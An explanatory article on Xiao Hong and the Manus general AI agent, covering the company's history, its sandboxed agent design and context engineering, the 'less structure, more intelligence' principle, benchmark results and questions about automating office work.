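# Xiao Hong on general AI agents and "less structure, more intelligence"

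## Who is Xiao Hong, and what does he mean by a general AI agent?

Xiao Hong, who also goes by Red, is a Chinese software entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief executive of Manus, a company now named after its product. On 6 March 2025 the company opened an invitation-only preview of the product, which it presented as the world's first general AI agent. A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system trained on text that produces text, code and decisions about what to do next. In an AI agent, a model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished the task. A general agent takes on any task a person might do on a computer, while a specialised one does a single job such as coding.

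Xiao was 33 at the launch and had spent about ten years building software on other companies' platforms. He studied software engineering in Wuhan. Feng's *Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says*, published in the South China Morning Post in March 2025, reports that he led fellow students there in launching several campus products. In 2015 he started a company whose first tool, Yiban Assistant, helped people run accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. His second, Weiban Assistant, did something similar for businesses. According to ChinaTalk's *Manus*, Weiban became the obvious replacement when a rival shut down in 2020, and the firm Minglue Technology eventually bought it. Xiao left Minglue in 2022 and founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, two months before ChatGPT came out. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension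 that put an AI assistant beside whatever page the user had open. Monica later reached 20 million users, according to RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*.

Xiao decided early not to train his own models, for commercial reasons. In a January 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said he would not consider it without a much larger business, and that he expected model services in China to merge into cloud computing, whose providers could then handle deployment for customers like him. He also admitted that he had been cautious about AI in the autumn of 2022. Poe, a product that offered many companies' models through one interface and grew quickly in early 2023, seems to have impressed him. He told investors that a perfected "shell" around other people's work, as Poe was, would still be a big deal. Butterfly Effect is likewise an application company, which builds products on models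 that other companies train. At launch, Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, as its co-founder and chief scientist Ji Yichao (Peak Ji) confirmed.

By then Xiao had a more ambitious argument for the same position, which he called the new Andy–Bill law. The original law observed that Bill Gates's Microsoft used up, with heavier software, whatever speed Andy Grove's Intel added to its chips. The blogger 立委 (2025), in *Xiao Hong (Red)*, retells Xiao's version from an interview he gave to the journalist Zhang Xiaojun. It holds that however strong models become, application companies can absorb the new capability and turn it into something users notice. But depending on other companies' models also limits where an application company can offer its products. Zhang Tao, the third co-founder and chief product officer, said in a July 2025 conversation transcribed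 by Data Phoenix that Anthropic and Google did not allow services built on their models in certain countries, and that the company had therefore never offered Monica in China.

The company, Butterfly Effect, moved to Singapore in July 2025, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, and Fortune (2025) reported a spokesperson's promise that no Chinese ownership would remain. Chinese authorities blocked the purchase on national-security grounds, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). Sacra's *Manus* dates the decision to late April 2026. On 1 September 2026, Manus announced that it was operating independently again under its founding team.

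### From filling in forms to handing over a task

In the interview with Zhang Xiaojun, Xiao placed agents at the end of a short history of AI products. The blogger 立委 gives the order, though the phrasing of each stage may be as much the blogger's as Xiao's. The history begins with Jasper, a tool for writing marketing copy that predates ChatGPT. Its users filled in fields such as the target audience and the theme. ChatGPT replaced the form with conversation. Monica had access to the page the user was reading, so it could offer to summarise an article without the user pasting in the text. Cursor, an editor for programmers, went from discussing code to writing it in the user's files. The last stage is the agent, which breaks a task into steps, works through them and reports back. It works asynchronously, so the user can assign a task, leave and get the result later.

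Along the way, the user has to supply less, first because the software accepts ordinary language and then because it finds the relevant material itself. The software also does more between the user's messages. According to the blogger, Xiao summed this up by saying that products had moved closer to ordinary people's habits while their capabilities grew.

This history is rather too tidy. It treats Xiao's own browser extension as a separate stage between two far better-known products, and the later stages did not replace the earlier ones. Manus was also not the only product in the final stage. OpenAI had already released Operator, which uses a web browser for the user, and Deep Research, which spends minutes compiling a report unattended. Anthropic had already released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The claim that Manus was first therefore depends on the word "general" and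 on the decision to give the agent a whole computer for whatever the user asked.

Xiao defines an agent more narrowly than the marketing around agents does. In remarks that Feng reported, he said an agent is "more like a human being" than a chatbot is because it doesn't only think and answer, but also interacts with its environment, collects feedback, and uses the feedback as a new prompt. A prompt is the text that a model receives as input, so the definition describes a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text it can see at that moment, including the instructions, its earlier actions and their results. It then writes a next action, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software performs the action and adds the outcome to the context, and the model reads again. The software that runs this loop and supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions is called the agent framework,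 or harness.

Xiao's favourite example came from a test during development, when the team asked the agent how many animals appeared at a particular moment in a YouTube video. The agent opened the video, used the fast-forward key to reach the right time, examined the picture and answered. Xiao said that it felt like creating a life. A model trained on much of the web has surely encountered YouTube's keyboard shortcuts, so the choice is less mysterious than his reaction suggests. But the example does show what he meant by feedback, because the agent could not know what was in the frame until it had moved the video there. It also shows how an agent differs from a hand-built workflow, in which developers fix the steps in advance and the model only fills them in. The company's slogan, "less structure, more intelligence", means that it prefers to let the model choose the steps.

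This definition does not require an agent to be general, since Cursor runs the same kind of loop on code. Zhang Tao makes the clearest argument for generality, and it concerns customers more than technology. He told the audience in July 2025 that every AI hackathon he had judged produced a trip planner, and that the technology usually worked. But most people travel only once or twice a year, so they forget the product between trips and the company must pay for advertising to win them back. Zhang argued that an agent that handles everything gives people a reason to open it every day. In the same conversation, however, he conceded that the odd one-off tasks that delighted new users did not bring them back daily, and that the company was now concentrating on research, documents and slides for knowledge workers. "General" therefore describes the range of tasks Manus accepts more accurately than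 the work the company tunes it for.

Xiao has since put the founding idea more simply. Manus' *The First Annual Letter*, from March 2026, opens with a line under his name: "AI shouldn't just think, it should also do." The rest of the letter is written on behalf of the whole team. The product's name reflects the same idea. It comes from the motto of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *mens et manus*, which means "mind and hand." Manus was meant to be the hand for other companies' models, which would serve as the mind.

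### The browser that came before Manus

The company's first attempt to let a model take actions was a web browser with AI built in. At its height, the project occupied 20 of the company's 40 employees, according to Summify's *Building Manus AI (first ever Manus Meetup)*, a machine-made summary of a company talk. The browser worked, and could summarise open tabs and sharpen images, but the team dropped it.

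Ji gave the fullest explanation in a December 2025 interview, recorded in English in a listener's notes, *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026). The plan had been to run small models on the user's own machine to save money and protect privacy. But models of about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) were much worse than the large ones in the cloud, and since a browser is online anyway, keeping the model offline gained little. The AI also got in the user's way when it took over the browser. People could do short tasks faster themselves, and for long ones they had to leave the computer on and unused until the AI had finished. Finally, people rarely change browsers, and Ji, who had built a successful iPhone browser while still at school, had come to think that the browser market suits large incumbents. AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus',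 the story of Manus. Its brains and hands* adds that there was also an awkward question inside the company about what the browser would offer that Monica did not.

Of these reasons, only the shared screen and the need to keep the laptop awake support giving the agent its own computer. Reluctance to switch would have hurt any new browser, even one without AI, and the weakness of small models is a reason only to run large ones remotely.

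Accounts differ on when this happened. AI Proem dates the browser to 2025 and says it took about six months, which cannot be right, because Manus came after the browser and was already in public preview on 6 March 2025. At the first of Zhang's user meetups, which began about a week after the launch, the company was already describing the browser as a past project. Summify also mentions Manus test results from early January. Its summary garbles some names, so the January date is only moderately reliable, but if that date and the six-month figure are both correct, the browser dates from 2024.

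Its replacement came from watching people use Cursor. Colleagues and acquaintances who could not program were using the editor to draw charts and process files. They ignored the code on the left of the screen and looked at the result on the right. Ji concluded that programming was a general way to get things done on a computer, but that most people would not want to see the code. So the team hid the code and moved the browser to a cloud sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in a data centre where the agent could browse, run code and store files without touching the user's own machine.

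### One task, from request to file

One of the launch demonstrations was screening job applications. The user uploads a compressed folder of résumés, states the job requirements, and asks for a ranking. WorkOS's *Introducing Manus* (2025) describes the result as detailed rankings in a CSV or Excel spreadsheet.

Tizkova explains in *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* that the request goes first to a planner. The planner is a model instructed to split the request into smaller tasks. For the résumés, a sensible list would be to unpack the folder, read each document, record what is relevant to the job, compare the candidates and write the table. Executing agents then carry out the tasks. At each turn, an agent picks one of 27 tools, gets the result and picks again, so Xiao's loop runs within each task.

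The agent does most of the résumé task in the terminal, a text window for typing commands. There it can unpack the archive, run a short program to extract the text and later run another to build the spreadsheet. The file store holds the original résumés, any notes and the finished table, so the agent can use work from earlier steps in later ones. The Rundown AI's *Manus* describes the agent going through the documents page by page and sorting the information by the chosen criteria before ranking the candidates. The agent has little need for the browser, a copy of Chromium, unless the user wants an applicant's claims checked online. It relies on the browser much more in another task that WorkOS describes, a search for a flat in San Francisco, where it gathered crime figures, rental trends and weather as well as listings.

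How the agents divide the work is less certain than which tools they have. WorkOS describes specialised sub-agents working in parallel. Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) report in *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* that an early user, Yong Qian, saw the system make a task list and perform the steps one by one. At launch, the company published no technical paper that would settle the matter.

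While the agent works, the user can watch the pages and commands it goes through in a side panel labelled "Manus's computer", and can replay the whole session afterwards. The user can also add an instruction partway through without restarting the task, or close the laptop and wait for a notification, according to Innovators Under 35's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025). The agent pauses for the user when a website requires a password or proof that the visitor is human, and it may also stop to ask a question.

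Early users had mixed experiences. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz praised the quality of Manus's output but found the agent slower than OpenAI's Deep Research. Others said it crashed mid-task and made factual mistakes, and Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". Mistakes are a particular problem when people leave the agent to work unsupervised. A recruiter who returns to a ranked table of candidates has no obvious sign that the agent misread a résumé, and checking the replay uses up some of the time saved.

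### What a separate computer gains and costs

The sandboxes came from E2B, a company that supplies virtual machines for AI agents. According to Tizkova, whose account is E2B marketing but gives specific engineering details, the team first tried Docker, a common way to package software so it runs in its own compartment. A new compartment took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the full operating system functions the agent needed to install programs. E2B's virtual machines started in about 150 milliseconds and behaved like complete computers.

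By January 2026 Manus was running every task on its own sandboxed machine. A user can therefore run several tasks at once without one overwriting another's files, and the tasks don't slow the user's laptop or stop when it is closed. Isolation also lets the company give the agent broad permissions. The agent may change system files or even wipe the disk, because the system replaces a ruined sandbox with a new one. An agent with that freedom on a personal computer could destroy years of work. However, replacing the sandbox does not undo actions that reach outside it, such as sending an email, and anyone the user invites to collaborate on a task can reach the files in its sandbox through the agent.

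Xiao's loop is expensive to run because every result goes back to the model as fresh input, and model companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Zhang estimates on the RAISE Summit page that agents consume about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat. Manus also pays for the virtual machine and any outside data services, and the credits it charges for a task reflect all three costs, according to Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year*. AI Proem put the company's spending at hundreds of thousands of dollars a day around the end of 2025. The cost was visible from the first week, when around two million people joined the waiting list. Zhang said at the time that the company was short of servers, which is consistent with the slowness and crashes early users experienced, though many observers thought the scarce invitation codes were a marketing trick.

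The sandbox's other drawback is that it starts without the user's documents, installed programs or logged-in websites. Uploading a folder of résumés is easy, but handing over a project spread across years of folders and a dozen accounts is much harder, and the agent has to pause for passwords because it can't continue alone. In March 2026, Manus' *Introducing My Computer* called this a "fundamental limitation" because people's most important work sits on their own machines. The company's remedy was a desktop application that lets the agent run commands on the user's computer. The user approves each command or chooses to trust a type of command in advance. The application works only while that computer is switched on, which was one of Ji's complaints about the browser.

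## What does "less structure, more intelligence" mean, and how far has it held?

A cloud sandbox gives an agent somewhere to work, but either the developers or the model must still decide which steps it takes there. The company's slogan, "less structure, more intelligence", means that the model should decide. Zhang Tao chose the slogan, and in a July 2025 conversation that Data Phoenix transcribed, he said he had personally put it at the bottom of the company's website. He also gave it as his answer when the host asked for the one thing that made Manus the best agent. He argued that predefined workflows and restrictive instructions hold models back. The slogan caught on quickly, and by mid-March 2025 it was the headline of The Star's *‘Less structure, more intelligence’*.

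It is therefore the company's principle more than a saying of Xiao's. The closest he comes to it in his interview with Zhang Xiaojun is a tip for founders, which 立委 describes as half joking. Xiao advised them to guess what models will be able to do next, build a product that needs that ability, and wait for a model company to release it. Like the slogan, this advice implies that a team has little reason to spend months on software that makes up for a model's present weaknesses. But Xiao's advice also depends on timing, and a founder who guesses wrong has a product that doesn't work.

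### One task done both ways

In a hand-built workflow for the folder of résumés, a developer decides that the software will extract the text of each file, ask a model to fill in fields such as years of experience, score the fields against the job requirements, and sort the scores into a spreadsheet. If one applicant has sent a photograph of a printed page, the extraction step returns no text, and unless the developer foresaw the problem, the applicant gets an empty row and a low score. An agent reads the empty result before choosing its next step, so it can recover by opening the file as an image or installing text-recognition software.

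Li Bojie, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, compared the two approaches to types of computer program in GeekPark's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025), a broadcast from the week after the launch. He likened workflows built on platforms such as Dify and Coze to compiled programs, which a developer prepares in full before they run, and Manus to an interpreted program, which the computer works out as it goes. Li also connected the slogan to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, arguing that the fewer constraints people impose on an AI system, the higher its ceiling. Still, he expected workflows and agents like Manus to coexist for a long time because they suit different jobs.

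In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a post on the company's blog, Ji (2025) reports that when Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats an action because its context is full of similar ones. Its judgements drift, and it sometimes makes things up. A workflow would have put every résumé through the same steps. Ji's remedy was to have the framework slightly vary the wording and layout of the recorded actions, which breaks the pattern.

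Xiao's own evidence for letting the model choose is the animal-counting test on YouTube. The agent used the fast-forward key without being told to, whereas a workflow could have used it only if a developer had thought of it beforehand. This one success shows that the model could do this and that the framework allowed it, but not how often the agent succeeded or whether the key was a good choice or a lucky one. Xiao told the story because it had astonished him, so it may not be typical. Measuring reliability would require a large set of such questions with known answers.

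### The structure that Manus does have

Manus has always had some structure around its model. It launched with a planner and tools, and it also relies on many other mechanisms, which are the main subject of Ji's July 2025 post. He calls this work context engineering, which means controlling what text the model sees at each step.

Much of it concerns cost. A model does a calculation for every token it reads, and a provider can store the results and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Ji gives Claude Sonnet's price as $3 per million fresh input tokens and $0.30 per million stored ones. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls. If the instructions fill 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the model reads 2.95 million tokens over the whole task, because it rereads everything at each step. That would cost $8.85 at the full price. Only 108,000 of those tokens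 are new, so reusing stored results for the rest cuts the cost to about $1.18. Any change to earlier text loses the saving from that point on. The framework therefore adds new material at the end, and Ji warns developers not to open their instructions with a timestamp that changes every second.

The same concern applies to tools, whose descriptions sit near the beginning of the context. Removing one in the middle of a task forces the model to reprocess nearly the whole context. It also confuses the model, because the context still shows earlier uses of a tool that is no longer described. Ji's team leaves all the descriptions in place and masks the unavailable tools. A model writes by scoring every possible next token, and masking blocks the tokens that would begin the name of a forbidden tool. Developers write the rules that determine which tools are available when. For instance, the agent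 must reply to a new user message before taking any other action.

Manus uses files as memory because long contexts are expensive and models perform worse as the context fills up. The agent can drop the text of a web page if it keeps the address, or a document if it keeps the file path, and fetch the material again if needed. Manus also kept a to-do list in a file and rewrote it as the task went on. Ji explained that this repeated the goal at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to drift from it. The framework keeps failed actions and error messages in the context, because they make the model less likely to repeat its mistakes.

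Almost none of this machinery determines how the agent should rank job applicants, and it would be the same for someone looking for a flat. The most reasonable reading of "less structure" is therefore less structure that decides the agent's steps, which is compatible with a large amount of engineering. The masking rules fit this reading less well because they sometimes decide what happens next. So do the confirmations that Manus requires before sensitive actions, although few users would want the company to remove those.

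### What Ji removed, and what he put in its place

If the slogan is right, the framework should also need less structure as models improve, and Ji says this has happened. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, a listener's transcript of an October 2025 talk, he tells other developers that the biggest gains since the launch all came from simplifying the system and trusting the model more. In July he had mentioned four rebuilds of the framework, and in the talk he put the number since March at four or five.

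One of the things Ji removed was the to-do list. In the spring, updating it had taken up about a third of the agent's actions in some tasks. Three months after his post presented the list as a deliberate technique, Ji came close to calling it stupid. He replaced it with a separate planning agent that the main agent calls like a tool. This saves tokens and lets a second model criticise the plan, but Ji described the new arrangement as more structured, and it is hard to count as less structure.

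The tools changed in a similar way. By October the model chose from only 10 to 20 basic functions, such as reading a file or running a command. The team had moved everything else into the sandbox, where the agent can run ready-made programs for converting files or recognising speech, or write its own scripts to fetch data from outside services. Ji thinks more than about 30 tools is too many for a model, though the shorter list probably doesn't leave the company with less software to maintain.

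His team also tried and gave up a less structured design called CodeAct, in which the agent acts only by writing code instead of choosing from a list of tools. A framework can force a tool request into a valid format but can't do the same for code, and Ji said that things went wrong. Manus now uses code mainly to process large amounts of data, and ordinary tool requests for much of the rest. In this case the company found that more structure worked better, at least with the models of 2025.

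The division of labour among agents supports the slogan better. A United Nations University article from the preview period compared Manus to an executive managing a team of specialised subordinates. In October Ji rejected designs with a designer agent, a programmer agent and a manager agent. He said that companies divide work that way because one person can hold only so much in mind, and that agents need not copy them. Manus had one large general-purpose executor and a planner, with a few small agents for jobs such as deciding what to remember about a user.

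Ji's method for judging whether a design will last is to keep the framework fixed and replace a weaker model with a stronger one. If the results improve a lot, the framework leaves room for better models, and if they hardly improve, it is probably holding the model back. This is sensible, because a cheap model next year may be as good as an expensive one today. But the method can't show that Manus's framework beats a much simpler one, which would require keeping the model fixed and changing the framework.

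### Three releases and their numbers

On 31 July 2025, Manus released Wide Research, a feature for tasks with many similar items. Ji's internal name for it was "agentic map reduce", after a programming method that splits a job among many computers and merges the results. The main agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps ten, and specifies the columns that each must fill in. The sub-agents work separately, and the framework forces every answer into those columns to produce a spreadsheet. This should help with the 20 résumés, since an agent that reads only a few is less likely to fall into a repetitive pattern. Developers fixed the pattern of splitting and collecting, but the model chooses the columns. This seems a good compromise between a workflow and an agent.

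Version 1.5 followed in October 2025 and could build complete web applications. Zhang told The Decoder, in *Manus 1.5 and Manus-1.5-Lite debut as the newest agentic AI releases*, that the company had improved the core platform rather than made a "website builder" feature. This is only partly convincing, because the company's own announcement says the agent can use ready-made server code, user accounts and a database, which are the parts a website builder would supply.

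Zhang had made a related prediction in July, when a user asked about building an Android app. He said models could not yet handle projects of that size, but might in about six months because Manus had kept its structure simple. Manus announced a mobile development feature in December. The timing was about right, but a purpose-built feature is weak evidence that better models alone were enough.

With version 1.5, Manus reported that the average task took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 in April. It also reported that quality on internal benchmarks had risen by 15% and user satisfaction by 6%. The company credited a re-architected engine. But model companies also released better models over those six months, and Manus was by then using models from Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Users may also have started asking for more quick slides and fewer long investigations, which would lower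 the average time without any improvement in the software. The company gave no breakdown of these causes.

The figures for Cascade, the framework introduced with Manus 2.0 in September 2026, are narrower. According to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, took 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run "in one tested configuration". The company didn't name the model or the tasks alongside these figures. If both systems ran on the same model, this would be a fair test of the framework's efficiency, but the figures don't cover the quality of the results. Cost also fell by more than token use did, so part of the saving must have come from something else, possibly more reuse of stored text, cheaper models for some steps or shorter use of the virtual machine.

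Cascade keeps a project light at first and adds specialised capabilities when the work needs them. This matches Ji's remark in his December 2025 interview, recorded in *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?*, that "everything added dilutes everything else." It fits less obviously with his July 2025 warning against loading tools partway through a task. Keeping the extra capabilities in the sandbox, outside the list of tools, would avoid the problem, and Ji was already moving toward this.

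Business customers have since pushed the product toward more structure. The Team Plan of October 2026 lets a company's administrators enforce a Skill, which is a reusable method for a type of work, when a process has to stay consistent. A recruiter, for example, may well want every candidate to go through the same steps, if only for fairness. The agent still fills in the details, but a person has chosen the method. A better model doesn't remove the need for a fixed method, because the customer wants consistency.

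### GAIA and the "wrapper" charge

At launch, the company's main evidence was GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Its questions have short answers that a program can check, but finding them may require browsing, writing code or reading images and unusual files. In the GeekPark broadcast, Li said that the easiest of its three levels needs at most one tool and fewer than five steps, the middle level needs several tools and five to ten steps, and the hardest needs longer combinations. Manus reported scores of 86.5%, 70.1% and 57.7% on the three levels, against 74.3%, 69.1% and 47.6% for OpenAI's Deep Research. It led by more than ten points on the easiest and hardest levels, but by only one point on the middle level.

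These scores compare whole products, each with its own model and framework, so they can't show that Manus won because it had less structure. They also did not match what Li found when he had both products write reports in five fields, where OpenAI's reports usually went deeper. He attributed this to training, since OpenAI had trained its model specifically for research while Manus used existing models. He thought Manus did better when a task involved images or needed code, for example to make an interactive chart.

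The GAIA result is now mainly of historical interest. Ji said in October 2025 that the benchmark was "super misaligned" with what users wanted, and that users disliked some models that scored well on it. He added that most public benchmarks test whether an agent can find information, and few test whether it can carry out a task. His team had come to rely most on users' one-to-five-star ratings of finished tasks. It also used its own automated tests, some of which required the agent to carry out actions, and had interns judge whether websites and charts looked good. Star ratings can miss errors, because a user may give five stars to a good-looking table with a mistake in it.

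The other dispute from the launch was whether Manus was only a "wrapper", a thin layer of software around other companies' models. Fortune reported in March 2025 that it was unclear how far the product merely built on Claude and Qwen. The company has always been open about using other companies' models, and Ji defends the choice by pointing to his previous start-up. He trained his own models there, and each round of training and testing could take one or two weeks. Then GPT-3 made those models irrelevant overnight. With context engineering, he can improve the product in hours. He wrote in the July post that the company wants Manus to benefit as models improve.

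He and Zhang also claim that Manus has an advantage over the model companies because it can pick the best model for each part of a task. In October 2025 Ji favoured Claude for code, Gemini for images and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics. A model company can respond by training its model to work with its own framework, as Li believed OpenAI had done for research. Ji thinks this would be a mistake for Manus, because the tools keep changing and a company that trained for all of them would end up building a general model anyway. Which advantage is larger probably depends on the task. Training seems to have worked better for deep research, at least in March 2025, while a job that mixes research, code and images gives more scope for choosing among models.

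The term "wrapper" correctly implies that the intelligence comes from the underlying models, but it understates the work done around them. Yet Zhang conceded in July 2025 that this work gave little lasting protection. He said the company shared its methods openly and that its only real defence was speed, which he thought kept it about three months ahead. If better models also need less and less built around them, as the slogan implies, an application company will have less to sell unless it keeps finding new things for the models to do.

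In September 2026 the company began charging separately for that surrounding layer. Manus Flex lets users connect an account with a model provider, pay the provider directly for the model, and spend Manus credits only on the other services. It also lets outsiders run the same model in Manus and in a much simpler framework, then compare the results.

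## Where does Xiao Hong think agents fit in human work?

Xiao hopes agents will take over enough desk work for people to spend less of their lives at desks. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said the white-collar lifestyle "may be a detour for mankind." For thousands of years, he said, work kept people physically active while they also developed a spiritual and cultural life. Long days of sitting and intense mental work have been common for only about a century, and he linked them to the spread of diabetes and high blood pressure. If AI took over desk work, people could work fewer hours, look after their health and give more time to culture.

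Xiao's account of history is selective. Most people in the past did physical work because they had to, and it wore out many of their bodies. Diabetes and high blood pressure also depend on diet and on how long people live. But the argument can still hold even if people in the past weren't healthy, provided that sitting for long hours does harm, which is well established, and that people would spend the freed hours in better ways, which is less certain.

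The larger gap in the argument is money, since most people sit at desks because they are paid to. If an agent can do half of an office worker's job, the worker could keep the full salary and go home at lunchtime, which is roughly what Xiao describes. But the employer could also dismiss half the workers, or keep everyone and expect twice as much work. Better software doesn't determine which of these happens. In the translated passage, Xiao doesn't say who would keep the income, or how people who lost their jobs would pay for the life he has in mind.

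Two guests in a separate ChinaTalk discussion, recorded shortly after the launch, gave reasons to doubt that workers would get most of the gain. Shawn Wang, of the AI engineering publication Latent Space, pointed out that companies selling agents can base their prices on the cost of human labour, charging perhaps $2,000 or even $20,000 a month. Part of the saved wages would then go to companies like Manus. The writer Rohit Krishnan suggested that AI could make labour markets much more liquid, and that in very liquid markets a few people tend to earn enormous rewards. Neither was replying to Xiao, and Krishnan said he held this view only sometimes.

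The company's own stories mostly avoid the problem. Manus's annual letter of March 2026 describes a mother who gave the agent a full day's work, got it back an hour later and spent the rest of the weekend with her children. This is Xiao's hope on a small scale, but the letter doesn't say whether she had an employer, who might have responded by giving her more to do. It also describes a florist in Singapore who built a tool for previewing bouquets and got more orders, but a florist with her own customers keeps what she gains. In October 2026, Manus advertised its business plan in a post, reproduced by Releasebot, that told companies the agent had helped its own team "stay lean" but didn't mention shorter hours.

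### A pair of hands

Ji describes a more modest purpose. As AI Proem paraphrases him, the Manus team wanted a tool that would lighten people's workload, for instance in new media, and it doesn't build with the aim of replacing human labour, though many people think AI will do that. Ji also said that a model is not equivalent to human intelligence, even though agents can complete tasks that humans do.

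The two views don't directly conflict. Ji was explaining what the team set out to make, and Xiao was imagining how society might change if such tools worked very well. People would also need labour-saving tools to work fewer hours. But for most people to leave desk work behind, agents would have to do most of it, and by then they would have replaced white-collar workers in any ordinary sense of the word. Ji's intention also has little effect on what customers do. A media company whose employees can each do more work with an agent may decide that it needs fewer employees.

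For now, the product seems to leave the user to set the goal and judge the result, while the agent does the work in between. In its June 2025 post *What we saw in the past three months*, Manus called this "true task delegation" and promised that users would keep "strategic control". It also acknowledged that many users didn't know what kind of complex task to give the agent, so it added templates and a chat mode where they could work out what they wanted.

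An employee's account of making a launch film for another Manus product shows what work the agent leaves to a person. The request came at nine in the evening, and the film was needed the next day. The agent read the company's notes and messages, helped sharpen the idea and, 76 minutes in, proposed three directions. The employee replied, "A. Make it." The agent drew a storyboard and made the film, which then took a few hours to polish. The account is marketing, but its description of how the time was spent is believable. The employee still worked late, mostly choosing and correcting.

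### How much the user has to step in

At launch, Manus started work without asking any questions. A March 2025 review on the blog 01.me criticised this and compared it unfavourably with OpenAI's Deep Research, which asked a few questions before beginning. Ji replied that the omission was deliberate, because questions would annoy frequent users and get in the way of running several tasks at once. Users could interrupt or redirect the agent at any time, or ask it to confirm the requirements with them first.

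In one example from the review, Manus was asked to research OpenAI's core team. It searched LinkedIn, where many of the company's researchers have no public profile, and returned people who were clearly not core researchers. A user who had seen the plan might have caught the mistake. But the reviewer also found charts that failed to display, which the agent hadn't detected. Those errors arose during the work, so approving a plan would not have prevented them.

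Manus kept moving towards less supervision for a while, saying in December 2025 that version 1.6 could handle more complex work with "significantly less supervision". Ji's position around that time was more mixed. He complained that many agents leave the user and the agent waiting for each other, and he wanted people to be able to correct a task midway without starting again.

In July 2026 the company added a formal review step, described in Manus' *Introducing Plan Mode*. When a user turns Plan Mode on, the agent checks whether the request is feasible, asks for any missing information, and writes a document setting out goals, steps and constraints. The user can edit the document, and the agent doesn't start building until the user confirms or dismisses it. Users can also turn the mode on partway through a task. In the post's headline, the company claims that most AI mistakes happen because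 nobody reviewed the approach, but it gives no figures for this.

Plan Mode is off unless the user asks for it, so Ji's defence of starting immediately still applies to ordinary tasks. He had already told users to ask for confirmation if they wanted it, and Plan Mode does much the same thing with a menu command. The company's emphasis has changed more than the default has. In 2025 it treated questions before a task mainly as a nuisance, but by 2026 it presented the lack of review as the main source of error.

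Reviewing a plan also takes knowledge. In one of the company's examples, the user notices that the agent has proposed a flat database table where the application needs several linked ones, and corrects it. A programmer would probably catch this mistake, but the annual letter says Manus is for customers like the 86-year-old linguist it describes, who had never programmed and would probably miss it.

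Manus Studio, the desktop workspace released in September 2026, lets people step in once the agent has produced something to edit. Its video editor puts the agent's clips, captions, music and effects on separate layers. The user can trim a shot or replace a song by hand and then give the project back, and the agent continues from the edited version. Previously, a small change to a video often meant generating all of it again. The game editor similarly lets a user change the colour of one character's hair without altering anything else.

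The company says the first version of a video is usually "80 to 90 percent there", and that people often care most about the rest. This is a sensible account of creative work, since users may not know what they want until they see a draft. It also differs from the idea of handing over a task and collecting a finished file. With Plan Mode and Studio together, users can now shape the work before, during and after the agent works on it, but they don't have to.

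### What a client would accept

The best available test of full delegation is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. According to AI Proem, Ji's team chose to focus on it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them collected from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

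In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, it must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

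Manus came first at release, with a rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Version 1.5 scored the same, and version 1.6 Max reached 2.92%, or one more project. On a later version of the leaderboard, Anthropic's Fable 5 leads with 15.8%, ahead of its Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.25%. That version has no result for Manus 2.0, so we can't tell from it how well the current product does.

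Part of the large rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year may come from a better test setup. The original agents had a budget of at most $30 per project. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Manus might have done better under the same conditions, especially with a newer model.

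The index is also a harsh test of what most people use Manus for. It includes a lot of design, video and 3D work, while Manus concentrates on research, documents and slides. Mazeika and colleagues note that other researchers had found models close to human performance on tasks such as writing and web search. The index excludes projects that need contact with the client, so the agent gets no corrections along the way. A video that is 90% finished counts as a failure, even if the client could fix it in ten minutes.

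But many of the failures were much worse than that. In Scale AI's analysis, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, some of them childlike, 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos cut short, for example, and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. A project could fail in more than one way. A user would have had to redo much of this work.

A newer test gives partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. This isn't comparable with an automation rate, because work can earn most of the marks and still be unusable. But it suggests current agents can save a good deal of labour when someone competent finishes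 the job.

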